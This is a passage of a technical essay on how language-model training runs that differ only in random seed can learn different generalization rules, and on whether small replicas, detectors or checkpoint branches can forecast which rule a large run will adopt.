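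Zhao and colleagues found one real threshold, which they call the minimum capacity for the task. With eight heads per layer, models needed at least three layers before any run could handle the longer problems. With six layers, they needed at least two heads per layer. As soon as models reached this minimum, a group of highly successful runs appeared, though most runs still failed. A developer who trained a single model just above the minimum could have wrongly concluded that models of that size can't do the task.

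One objection is that strict scoring creates the two clusters. A model might get steadily better at each digit and still fail every problem until all the digits are right. To check this, the researchers took the loss on the worst token in each answer and averaged it over all problems:

error = (1/*N*) Σ max *L*ᵢ

*N* is the number of problems, and *L*ᵢ is the loss on token *i* of an answer. This measure changes smoothly as the probabilities change, but the runs still fell into two clusters. The researchers saw the same contrast when they continued training Qwen language models. Across 80 seeds, the distribution of losses had a single peak, but MMLU results formed clusters.

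The cluster of failed runs did disappear at the largest widths and depths in an easier task, where models learned to count from one number to another. The sequences had up to 30 numbers in training and 60 in the test. As four-layer models got wider, their chance of success first fell and then rose. In the addition task, some runs failed even at the largest sizes.

### When the data support two rules

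Successful and failed runs are easy to rank in the addition task. In other cases, two siblings learn different rules, and each applies its rule consistently. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied this in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, using Li and colleagues' task of turning statements into questions. The training questions again fit two rules, moving the main clause's auxiliary or moving the first auxiliary in the sentence. On the unfamiliar test sentences, a model scores 100% if it follows the main-auxiliary rule and 0% if it follows the first-auxiliary rule.

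The researchers influenced the choice through a second task, in which the model copied statements. Some statements had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". There, the verb that belongs to "unicorn" comes after another verb, so tracking the sentence's structure helps the model. Others had the clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", where nearby words are usually enough.

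Fifty seeds were trained on each mixture of data. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, none of the 50 runs learned the main-auxiliary rule. When all the statements had one, most runs strongly favoured the rule. When the data contained both kinds of statement, the outcome depended much more on the seed. All runs were perfect on familiar questions, whatever the mixture.

Many runs trained on mixed data never settled. Their accuracy on unfamiliar sentences swung up and down for the whole of training. Qin and colleagues measured this with total variation, the average size of the change between one checkpoint and the next:

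TV = (1/|*T*|) Σ |Acc*ₜ* − Acc*ₜ*₋₁|

Acc*ₜ* is the accuracy on unfamiliar sentences at checkpoint *t*, and |*T*| is the number of checkpoints. If a run scores 0%, 60%, 20% and 80% at four successive checkpoints, its accuracy changes by 60, 40 and 60 points, an average of 53. The researchers tested a checkpoint every 2,000 steps for 300,000 steps, so a run that switched once from 0% to 100% and stayed there would have a total variation of only about 0.7 points. The measure therefore detects repeated swings but is hardly affected by a single late change of rule.

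Across these mixtures, the stable runs all finished at 0% or 100%. The less stable a run was, the less consistently it applied either rule, and the two clusters were clear only after the researchers excluded the unstable runs. An unstable run's final score depends partly on when training stops, so even a perfect comparison with runs from other seeds would not reliably predict it.

Total variation is practical for a frontier developer because it can be computed from the checkpoints of a single run, given test inputs on which the rules disagree. The developer can then see whether the run has settled, but can't tell from total variation which rule an unsettled run will end up with.

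Data variety also mattered. Qin and colleagues varied the number of sentence structures among the copied statements with clauses in the middle. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models used the main-auxiliary rule only on structures they had seen. With five to 20, many runs were unstable. With at least 50, runs reliably settled on the main-auxiliary rule.

This gives some reason to expect less variation between frontier runs, whose training data are extremely varied. But a large dataset can contain little evidence about a particular choice, as MNLI did about word overlap. The researchers warn that results from such controlled data may not carry over to larger models or to training on many tasks at once.

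### Larger models can also differ more

Zhao and colleagues repeated the question task with models of different depths, training 80 seeds at each depth. In these runs, 90% of the copied statements had a clause in the middle. Most three-layer models scored in a single cluster around 70%, and few reached 100%. They seem to have been too small to learn either rule fully. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models were individually more consistent, but their scores differed much more from seed to seed.

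This result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that variation shrinks with model size. Variation may instead rise and fall separately for each skill. If a run learns a skill with probability *q*, the variance of the outcome across seeds is *q*(1 − *q*). This is zero when no run learns the skill or when every run does, and it is highest when *q* is one half. As models grow, runs with different seeds would stop differing on skills that only some of them used to learn, and start to differ on harder skills that none of them could learn before.

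Several results fit this account. Counting models stopped failing at the largest sizes, while addition models kept failing. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median difference between the highest and lowest learning scores was 0.02. The few phenomena with larger differences tended to have relatively low accuracy. One type of clause marker, for example, had a mean accuracy of 75% and a mean difference of 0.18. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because siblings that all score close to 100% can't differ much.

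Multi-step reasoning could be one of the harder skills. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, did no better than guessing on the simplest questions that require combining two facts. Changing the random initialization or data order could shift their benchmark scores by two to four points. Allen-Zhu also argues that when training data lack examples of intermediate difficulty, models may learn harder reasoning late and unpredictably, which makes the outcome more sensitive to the seed.

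The account works less well when both outcomes are complete rules, as in the question task. More capacity helps a model learn some rule consistently, but it doesn't necessarily favour one of the two. Siblings might then differ in which rule they learn at any size, unless the data exclude one. For a developer worried about behaviour in unfamiliar situations, this difference matters more than a temporary one in ability. The six-layer models show that it can appear as models grow, but they are far too small to show how long it lasts as models grow further.

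### What nobody has measured at frontier scale

There appear to be no published seed ensembles of frontier runs, and very few of models with more than seven billion weights. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* says repeated seeds are uncommon even in pretraining comparisons at its own scale, and cites two recent comparisons of models with one to eight billion weights that use a single run per method. Cost was already an obstacle when models were smaller. *Pythia* (2023) decided against repeated runs because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million.

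The ten 7B runs are a weak substitute for frontier runs. Leading models often train on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 50 times as many as these runs. The ten runs also differed only in their initial weights, so they can't show the effect of data order. Nobody has published KL divergences between frontier runs that differ only in seed, their agreement on individual answers, or their scores on tests that distinguish between two rules. Later training also adds uncertainty. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds and found moderate variation in their cognitive biases, slightly more than in their MMLU scores. Reinforcement learning could widen or reduce such differences.

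Repeating a frontier run once would show how often the two runs give the same answer and how far apart their probabilities are, because every question or token provides a separate comparison. It would reveal much less about outcomes that are rare across runs. If one run in ten learned a different rule, two runs would differ in the rule they learned only 18% of the time, and even a set of ten runs would miss the rarer rule 35% of the time.

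## Can many small replicas replace the missing siblings?

A developer who can't afford ten frontier runs can still afford hundreds of small ones. If a model and its dataset shrink by the same factor, the compute for a training run falls by the square of that factor. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. At that price, a run with a thousandth of the weights and a thousandth of the data would cost about $490, and a hundred seeds about $49,000. Small models tend to use chips less efficiently and need extra tuning, but they would still take up a tiny part of the budget.

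A small replica is a much smaller model that a developer trains on the same kind of data as the large model, using a scaled-down version of the same recipe. Replicas might show the recipe's average outcome, such as its expected benchmark score, and the odds of each generalization strategy, meaning the share of seeds that end up following it. A developer could also use replicas to build a detector, a measurement that separates runs with different strategies, and apply it to the large model. Averages and odds are the same for every seed, so only the detector can provide information about the developer's particular run.

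### What a replica has to match

A fairly simple way to check whether a small run is a good copy of a large one is to compare their loss curves. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the loss at each point in training by the final loss and plots the result against the fraction of training completed. For models with between about 100 million and 3.9 billion weights, these curves nearly coincided when three features of the recipe matched, including the number of training tokens per weight and the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over the run.

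The remaining feature was the timescale of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A common optimizer, AdamW, in effect averages its recent updates. The timescale is the approximate length of that average as a fraction of the whole run:

*τ* = *B* / (*ηλD*)

Here *B* is the number of tokens in a batch, *η* is the learning rate, *λ* is the weight decay and *D* is the total number of training tokens. If a replica trains on a thousandth of the data and nothing else changes, *τ* becomes a thousand times larger. To return *τ* to its original value, the developer has to use smaller batches, a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay.

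Comparing whole loss curves is a stricter test than comparing final losses. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that when researchers scaled the settings incorrectly, the curves of small models did not coincide, even when their final losses were practically identical. A replica can therefore reach the expected loss without training in the same way.

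A matching curve also gives a single large run a baseline, which it otherwise lacks. Bergsma and colleagues used a model with 500 million weights as the reference for one with 1.8 billion. They didn't yet know the larger model's final loss, so they chose the value that best aligned the two curves between 25% and 50% of training. The larger run began to drift from the reference at about 60% of training, but its own loss rose visibly only after 90%. The drift had started when the job restarted on a different hardware allocation. The researchers traced it to a numerical error that occurred only with certain batch sizes, fixed the error, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

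This is good evidence that small runs can help catch faults in a large one. It's much weaker evidence about generalization strategies, because two runs can have the same loss curve and follow different rules on unfamiliar inputs. The baseline is also imperfect for loss. When models were trained on 234 tokens per weight, the larger ones deviated from the common curve late in training, because their training loss fell further than expected while their loss on other text did not.

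Small models are also harder to tune. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen settings, only 7.9% of those with 4 million weights came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% of those with 134 million. They then used models with 4 to 34 million weights to predict the loss of larger ones, up to 268 million. With four settings per size, they found no usable trend. The trend was still unreliable with 16 settings, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate with 256. Bad tuning could make a replica's odds of learning a strategy misleading, as well as its loss, since weight decay alone changed which rule the bracket models tended to learn.

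The data are the hardest part of the recipe to scale down. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) cites several studies in which scaling laws held only as long as the composition of the pretraining data stayed the same. Even a proportional sample can lose variety, which mattered a great deal in Qin and colleagues' experiments. If the large run's data contain 50,000 documents that contradict a shortcut, a thousandth of the same mixture contains about 50, and those may cover only a few kinds of sentence. The developer could add more of these documents, but then their proportion would be wrong. We don't know in general whether the proportion, the number or the variety matters most.

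### Equal steps are not equal stages

To learn from replicas before the large run ends, a developer has to know which point in a small run corresponds to the current point in the large one. The number of training steps is a poor guide, as Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, found by tracking a very simple kind of attention head. A one-back head directs its attention from each token to the one just before it. Trott scored every head on this:

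*R* = [1/(*n* − 1)] Σ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1), summed from *i* = 2 to *n*

*A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the weight the head gives to the previous token from position *i*, and *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence. If a sentence has four tokens and the three weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

Trott measured these scores in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, using sentences from ten English stories. In all four sizes, strong one-back heads appeared at around step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. Siblings developed them on almost the same schedule, with an average correlation of 0.99 between their curves. The average correlation between different sizes was 0.95, but larger models developed the heads earlier and more steeply, and their strongest heads reached higher scores. Because a 410M model is further along than a 14M one at the same step,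 a developer who compared the two directly could mistake an effect of size for something unusual about the run.

These differences were small, and one-back attention is so useful for predicting text that we could expect every model to learn it. There's less reason to expect such regular timing for a strategy that only some seeds adopt.

Comparing runs by the fraction of training completed doesn't fully solve the problem. The Pythia models all trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 21,000 tokens per weight for the smallest model Trott studied and 730 for the largest. A replica with 10 million weights and 20 tokens per weight would train on only 200 million tokens, a tenth of what the Pythia models had trained on when their one-back heads appeared. Smaller batches might make the heads appear after fewer tokens, but the replica could still finish training without developing them.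 It's probably safer to align runs by events, such as the appearance of a particular head, and to check that the order of events is the same at several sizes.

The heads also formed in different layers. In the 14M models, the strongest one-back heads tended to be in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A detector should therefore identify a head by what it does, regardless of its layer. Li and colleagues' definition for the question task would need changing, because it only counts heads in the first three of six layers.

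### How well do averages carry over?

Developers already use small models to choose training data, so averages are the best-studied part of the problem. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights and with three seeds, all with 100 tokens per weight. They compared every pair of datasets to measure how often the one that produced the better small model also produced the better large one.

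Comparing models with 150 million weights identified the right dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. These models take roughly 2% of the compute of the largest ones. None of the eight methods tested that fit a curve to several sizes and extrapolate it gave better decisions for the same compute. In principle, extrapolation should have an advantage when one dataset starts behind another and overtakes it as models grow, because a comparison at a single size can't detect that.

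The result depended heavily on the test. Very small models gave useful predictions on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were close to useless until the experiments were nearly as large as the final runs. Some tests became predictable when the researchers replaced accuracy with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Small models solved almost nothing on two programming tests, so their accuracy was uninformative, but the probabilities still differed between datasets and predicted about 80% of the comparisons correctly. The same change did not help with two mathematics tests.

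*DataDecide* is little help in forecasting a single run, because it deliberately averages over seeds. It defines the better dataset as the one with the higher mean score across three runs of a billion-weight model. For some datasets, the scores of individual runs at that size had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on most tests.

Even the averages can depend on small choices in the replica's recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125M model on two versions of the same web dataset, one with more duplicates removed. The original version was better at an ordinary learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the ranking. To address this, they trained the small models with a tiny learning rate, which raised the rank correlation between the 125M models and fully tuned models with a billion weights to above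 0.95 across 23 datasets.

This works well for ranking datasets, but it would not be a safe basis for forecasting strategies.

 

A replica with a tiny learning rate doesn't go through the same training as the large run, so there is no particular reason to expect its seeds to adopt each rule as often as seeds of the large run would.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed scores improving smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Results also depended on details of the setup. Which of two pretraining datasets looked better for a question-answering test depended on the text the researchers used to measure the loss. Scores on another test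 rose cleanly in one study and changed direction in a second, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

The 39% and the 80% in *DataDecide* are compatible because a developer can often tell which of two datasets is better without being able to predict either score. Some of the irregular trends may also come from the seed. In the counting task, Zhao and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each of 250 seed numbers, with one model at each size. Some curves rose steadily and others jumped, though the data and settings were the same.

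### Extrapolating the odds of a strategy

Estimating the odds that a model adopts a strategy takes many seeds at each size, and a developer then has to extrapolate the trend in those odds to a much larger model. In an invented example, a developer trains 50 seeds at each of three sizes. If *q* is the share of seeds that adopt the strategy, the log-odds are ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)].

| Weights | Seeds that adopt the rule | Log-odds | Constant rise in log-odds | Levelling off at 80% |
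|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 10 of 50 | −1.39 | 20% | 20% |
| 20M | 25 of 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 40M | 40 of 50 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| 80M | not trained | | 94% | 80% |
| 2.56B | not trained | | 99.99% | 80% |

The log-odds rise by 1.39 with each doubling, which multiplies the odds by four. The odds are 4 to 1 at 40 million weights. After six more doublings, they would be 4 × 4⁶, or 16,384 to 1, so the developer would expect more than 99.9% of large runs to adopt the rule.

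A curve that levels off at 80% passes through the same three points and implies that one large run in five would not adopt it. The curve does not have to level off exactly at the last observation. A smoother S-shaped curve with the same 80% ceiling passes through the first two points and predicts about 36 adopters out of 50 (72%) at 40 million weights. Observing 40 is consistent with that prediction, since the uncertainty from using only 50 seeds runs from about 67% to 89%.

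Lourie, Cho and colleagues met the same difficulty with loss. They compared transformers that apply normalization before certain operations with transformers that apply it after them. The second design eventually had the lower predicted loss when each design was allowed its own irreducible loss, the level that no amount of scaling can get below, but the first stayed lower when both shared one irreducible loss. Separate samples of small runs gave similar predictions for models near the sizes tested but very different estimates of the irreducible loss, which mostly determines the forecast for a much larger model.

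In the invented example, another 50 seeds at 80 million weights would help, because the developer would expect about 47 to adopt the rule if the log-odds keep rising and 40 if the share has levelled off. A ceiling of 97% would be much harder to detect, since even if all 50 seeds at some larger size adopted the rule, the true share could plausibly be as low as 94%. This matters if the alternative rule is dangerous, because a 3% chance of getting it is very different from a one in 16,000 chance.

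Both shapes are plausible for real models, since making models larger eliminated failures in the counting task but did not eliminate the rival rule in the question task. The trend can also reverse, as it did when four-layer counting models became wider, although the successful runs kept improving. A forecaster who had seen only the narrower models would have predicted the wrong direction. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasts for large models need both the probability of success and the performance of successful runs, but their experiments report that probability at each size and don't test any forecast of it.

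### Replicas that are too small or too shallow

More seeds reduce sampling error but can't make up for replicas that are unable to learn the strategy. The addition models needed at least three layers to learn it. A developer who saw 0 successes in 200 two-layer runs might calculate that the true rate is almost certainly below 1.5%, which would be correct for two-layer models but badly wrong for larger ones. The developer also couldn't extrapolate a trend from these runs, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity.

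Making the replicas wider doesn't necessarily help. Zhao and colleagues found that one-layer models failed to count beyond the training length at every width they tried. The models were nearly perfect at familiar lengths, so a developer running ordinary tests would not see the failure.

Depth is a particular problem because replicas of a deep model are usually shallow. In the model family that Bergsma and colleagues trained, the smallest model had 13 layers and the largest had 40, but their loss curves nearly coincided. Depth had a large and irregular effect on which rule the bracket models learned, however, so models with matching loss curves may still have different odds of learning a given rule. A developer could keep the full depth and make each layer very narrow, but then the replica would differ from the large model in width.

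Replicas can also leave a strategy off the list. A forecaster who trained only one-layer bracket models would have seen counting and the first-bracket rule, but never nesting. The probabilities for the observed rules would add up to 100%, so the forecast would look complete. Nobody knows in advance which rules only a large frontier model can represent, and these may include the ones that most concern its developer.

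Measuring probabilities can sometimes reveal an ability before accuracy does, as it did for programming in *DataDecide*. A developer could record how much probability each replica gives to the answers that each rule predicts. This helps only if the replicas already slightly favor the rule's answers and someone has thought of the rule.

König and colleagues make the general point that experiments on small models can't establish whether their results carry over to large ones, which takes further experiments at a larger scale. A developer could fit the trend on replicas with up to 100 million weights and test it on several billion-weight models trained from different seeds. If the trend held, the developer could be more confident about extending it to the next larger scale, though the gap to a frontier model would still be much larger than the gap between the replicas and the billion-weight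 models.

### Applying a detector to the large run

A detector avoids some of these problems because it uses a measurement of the large model itself. The developer trains many small replicas, tests which rule each one follows, and looks for an internal feature that distinguishes replicas that follow different rules. This only works if the feature exists at both sizes and means the same thing in each. The state models that van der Wal and colleagues transferred from small Pythia models to larger ones partly met this requirement, but they detected failed training rather than which rule a model had learned.

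Another option is to use probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the input, such as whether a text is positive or negative, from a model's internal state. That state is a list of numbers, and two models can represent the same information with different numbers. In a simplified case, each model's state is a single number, and the large model's number is always twice the small model's plus 3. A probe that flags values above 5 in the small model is then equivalent to one that flags values above 13 in the large model.

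Real states have thousands of numbers, so the conversion uses a matrix *A* and a vector *b*:

*h*′ = *Ah* + *b*

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under certain technical conditions, such a conversion connects the final internal states of two models that always give the same outputs. Lee and Kondor also transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, both models with seven billion weights, without labelled examples from Mistral-7B.

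Similar conversions work between models of different sizes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved probes and steering vectors between small and large language models and recovered much of their original performance. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also reports that steering vectors from small models can keep their effect in larger ones. However, Chen and colleagues found that features representing meaning and features representing structure differed noticeably in how well they transferred.

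These results are encouraging because the developer needs only one large model. But the probes detect properties of an input, while the rule that a run has learned is a property of the whole model. One replica can therefore provide thousands of labelled sentences for a sentiment probe but only one labelled example of a run that learned to nest brackets. Lee and Kondor's theorem also assumes that the models behave alike, and two runs that learned different rules behave differently on the inputs that matter. A conversion fitted on familiar text could fail on those inputs.

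Attention heads are closer to what a developer needs, but the evidence for them is modest. In the question task, 85% of the models that followed the main-auxiliary rule had the predictive type of head, but Li and colleagues' figures imply that about 54% of the other models had it too. If replicas suggest that 80% of runs adopt the rule, finding the head in the large model would raise the estimated chance that it follows the rule to about 86%, and not finding it would lower that chance to about 57%. This assumes that the head is equally informative at both sizes, which nobody has tested.

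The estimate from the replicas also determines how seriously a developer would take the detector. If the log-odds rise at a constant rate, the starting estimate for the invented 2.56B model is 99.99%. A missing head would lower it only to about 99.98%, so the developer would probably dismiss the warning. If the curve instead levels off at 80%, the same missing head would leave a 43% chance that the model had learned a different rule.

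## Can branches from the run's own checkpoints replace them?

A branch is a run that continues from a checkpoint of another run with new randomness or changed settings. A branch avoids the main weakness of a small replica because it has the same size, architecture and data as the large run. It can also be the second model in a loss barrier measurement. The run and its branch start from the same weights, so their neurons are in the same order and the developer doesn't have to align them.

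The drawback is that a branch shares its parent run's training up to the checkpoint where it starts. If the parent has settled on a rule by then, every branch will follow that rule, even where a run with another seed would have learned something else.

### When does a run settle?

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) introduced a test for this in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They train an image classifier for *k* steps, make two copies, and train each to the end with a different data order and different random changes to the images. Then they test 30 mixtures along the straight line between the two finished networks. If the highest error among the mixtures exceeds the average error of the two networks by less than 2%, they call the network stable at step *k*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls this kind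 of test a forked-run experiment.

When the copies separated at the very start, the error between them usually rose to the level of guessing. The only exception was a small network for recognizing digits. The other networks became stable later:

| Network | Training images | Stable after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 1.5% of training |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (a large photo collection) | 16% |
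| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers between copies depended on the state of the network at step *k*, not on how much training remained. Frankle and colleagues tested this by restarting the learning-rate schedule after copying the networks and training the copies for the full number of steps. Late copies then had as much time to drift apart as early ones, but the barriers were the same as before.

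The figures in the table come from test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point the researchers tried. The point at which a network counts as stable therefore depends on the data used to measure the barrier, even when both sets contain the same kind of picture.

A new data order disturbs a copy at every remaining step. *The Butterfly Effect* instead changes the weights of one copy once, then trains both copies with the same data order and other randomness. For ResNet-20, changing one weight at the start produced a large barrier. Small changes made just 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Halfway through training, only a change about a tenth as large as the initial weights produced any barrier. Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had come to compute different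 things.

Language models also seem to enter a particular region of weights early. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights and changed one of the 256 text sequences in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. They used three passages and eight seeds, and compared each model with an unaltered twin. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one of the two readable passages predicted it measurably better than models that had not, but by the end of training the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

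The weights, however, ended up 44% as far from the twin's weights as siblings' weights are from each other. The loss barrier between the two models was still only 0.15, compared with 4.93 between siblings.

Changing one sequence disturbs training much less than changing the data order, so this result doesn't show that ordinary branches from step 200 would stay as close. A barrier of 0.15 also may not be negligible, since the barrier between the BERT clusters on MNLI was about as low.

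### The same basin can hold different behaviour

Branching after the first fifth of training may still be useful, because branches with no loss barrier between them could follow different rules. Researchers usually measure barriers on familiar data, where the rules that interest a forecaster agree. In the bracket task, a model that counts and a model that nests both have a loss close to zero on familiar strings. Every mixture of the two could also have a low loss on those strings, while the two models gave opposite answers on unfamiliar ones.

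Networks without a barrier between them still differ in measurable ways. *The Butterfly Effect* reports that their internal representations are not identical, and suggests that they treat some individual examples differently. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the branching experiment with ResNet-110 and measured the curvature of the loss along the line between branches. Later splits produced smaller loss barriers, but changes in curvature became relatively more important. Low loss along the whole line is therefore only one way two branches can be close.

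Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small models that predict text one byte at a time and measured their disagreement directly. To compare two models, they pooled the models' predictions and calculated how far the loss fell below the two models' average loss. This reduction, called the spread, is zero if the models always agree. The table shows how much of the spread between independent runs remained when the two models shared the first part of their training, for the five largest sizes (about 3 to 170 million weights).

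| Training shared before the branch | Disagreement that remained |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–95% |
| 2.5% | 83–89% |
| 12.5% | 66–70% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |

The researchers summarize the loss of disagreement with a formula:

share lost ≈ 0.857 × (*b*/*T*)^0.445

Here *b* is the amount of data before the branch and *T* is the amount in the whole run. Branching halfway loses about 63% of the disagreement between independent runs, and branching with a tenth of the run left loses about 82%. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the latest branches in the experiment started 62.5% of the way through the run. The formula fails near the end of training, because it predicts that two branches with no training left will have 14% of the disagreement between independent runs, when they are in fact identical. The formula is also based on only one parent run and one independent run at each size.

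Branches that shared 2.5% of training kept most of their disagreement, although ResNet-20 was already stable at about that point and the barriers in Speck and Shepard's language models were already low. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and disturbances, but it suggests that a run can enter its final basin long before its behavior on individual inputs is fixed.

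But the spread describes probabilities on ordinary text, so the only way to tell which rule each branch follows is to test it on inputs where the rules disagree.

When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained the late branches with LoRA, which takes fewer resources than updating all the weights, the disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four. They also rewarded a branch for disagreeing with its parent, which raised the disagreement by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but mostly by making the branch a worse model. This would therefore be a poor way to find out what models the run might naturally have produced.

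### The odds given the run so far

We can use siblings to estimate how often a recipe leads to a rule, and branches to estimate how likely one run is to end up with that rule, given its history up to the checkpoint.

Suppose that 70% of seeds learn to nest brackets, and that by the halfway point three-quarters of runs have a 90% chance of nesting and the other quarter have a 10% chance (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%). A developer whose only run is in the smaller group would learn from siblings or replicas only that 70% of runs nest. If the developer trained ten branches from the halfway point, about nine would probably count and one would nest, which is far more useful for predicting this run.

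The same ten branches would be misleading about the recipe. Most seeds would have learned to nest, but the branches wouldn't show this because something in the first half of this run had nearly ruled it out. A developer who dislikes the forecast and wants to know whether starting over would help needs the replicas, or branches from much earlier. Branches from several checkpoints can also show when the outcome became fixed. If branches from 10% of the way through training split between the rules and those from 30% all learn the same one, it probably became fixed between those points.

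This limits how well branches can replace siblings in their other roles. The weight-statistics methods need a baseline, and late branches provide a very narrow one. If a run's weights have a total magnitude of 40 while its siblings would average 30, the branches might all lie between 39 and 41, and the run would look normal compared with them.

A detector needs labelled examples of runs that learned each rule, so it can't be trained on branches that all learned the same one.

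Branches work well as the second model when measuring loss barriers, and clusters among them would suggest that the run could still develop in more than one way. But if all the branches lie close together, the developer has found only one cluster and doesn't know what the others would have looked like.

### A new stage can reopen the choice

Within the ResNet-20 runs, models became steadily harder to push off course as training continued, but this isn't always true when a pretrained model is trained further on new data.

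*The Butterfly Effect* fine-tuned MultiBERT models from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and two million steps of pretraining, perturbing one copy each time. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. The researchers also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Later checkpoints led to higher barriers. They suspect that a heavily pretrained model can become so closely fitted to its original data that small disturbances during fine-tuning have larger effects.

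The hundred BERT models are an even clearer example, because they all branched from one fully pretrained checkpoint and their results on the HANS sentences still differed widely.

To forecast the released model's behaviour, a developer therefore has to run the branches through the later stages of training too, including any change of data near the end of pretraining and any reinforcement learning. Branches that behave alike after pretraining could still behave differently after fine-tuning.

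### Can a branch finish before the run does?

A forecast has to arrive before the outcome. If a developer trains a branch from the current checkpoint on as many chips as the main run uses, both will finish at the same time. To learn anything in advance, the developer has to pause the main run, give the branch more chips, or make the branch shorter.

The usual way to shorten a branch is to lower the learning rate early. In warmup-stable-decay, a common schedule, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of training, and falls to zero in a final cooldown. According to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (Dremov, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the cooldown typically takes around 20% of training. The model's predictions improve sharply during this stage. A developer can start a cooldown from any checkpoint in the constant stage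 and get a usable model without training on the rest of the data.

Open projects regularly branch from checkpoints, although for other reasons. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes lowering the learning rate to zero at intervals during the training of a 7-billion-weight model to see how well it is doing. The developers also used short cooldowns of about 10 billion tokens to test new data sources, including more than 80 for mathematics data alone, and longer ones of 100 billion tokens to test whole mixtures. Outsiders can do the same with a released checkpoint. *KletterMix* (2026), a study of German training data, ran five separate cooldowns of 12 billion tokens from the same 7-billion-weight checkpoint, changing only the data mixture.

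The previous generation of these models provides the closest thing to a small set of sibling branches. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes training three copies of one checkpoint on the same data in different orders while lowering the learning rate. Averaging the three models' weights consistently gave a model as good as the best of them or better. This would be hard to explain if large loss barriers separated the branches, so they probably all ended in one basin.

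These projects judge the branches by benchmark scores, which can't show whether a shortened branch follows the same rule that the full run would. There is good reason to doubt that it always does, because a cooldown estimates what the model would be like if training ended soon, while the main run still has more data to train on.

The bracket models often settled on nesting late, so a cooldown that started too early could have stopped some of them before they did. A low learning rate limits how far the weights can still move, as *Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out, and this makes such a late change less likely. A cooldown might also freeze one of Qin and colleagues' unstable runs at whichever rule it was using at the time, making the branch look more stable than its parent.

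The shape of the cooldown also influences how much the branches differ. Dremov and colleagues started from one checkpoint of a 210-million-weight model and tried several ways of lowering the learning rate, each with several data orders. They split the average shortfall of the resulting models into two parts:

average *L*(*m*ᵢ) − *L*(*m*\*) = [*L*(*m̄*) − *L*(*m*\*)] + [average *L*(*m*ᵢ) − *L*(*m̄*)]

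Here *L* is the loss, *m*ᵢ is the model from data order *i*, *m̄* is the average of those models' weights, and *m*\* is a better reference model, made by averaging models with longer cooldowns. The first bracket measures how far the group is from the reference model, and the second measures how much its members differ. Keeping the learning rate high for longer made the second bracket larger and the first smaller, while lowering it quickly did the opposite.

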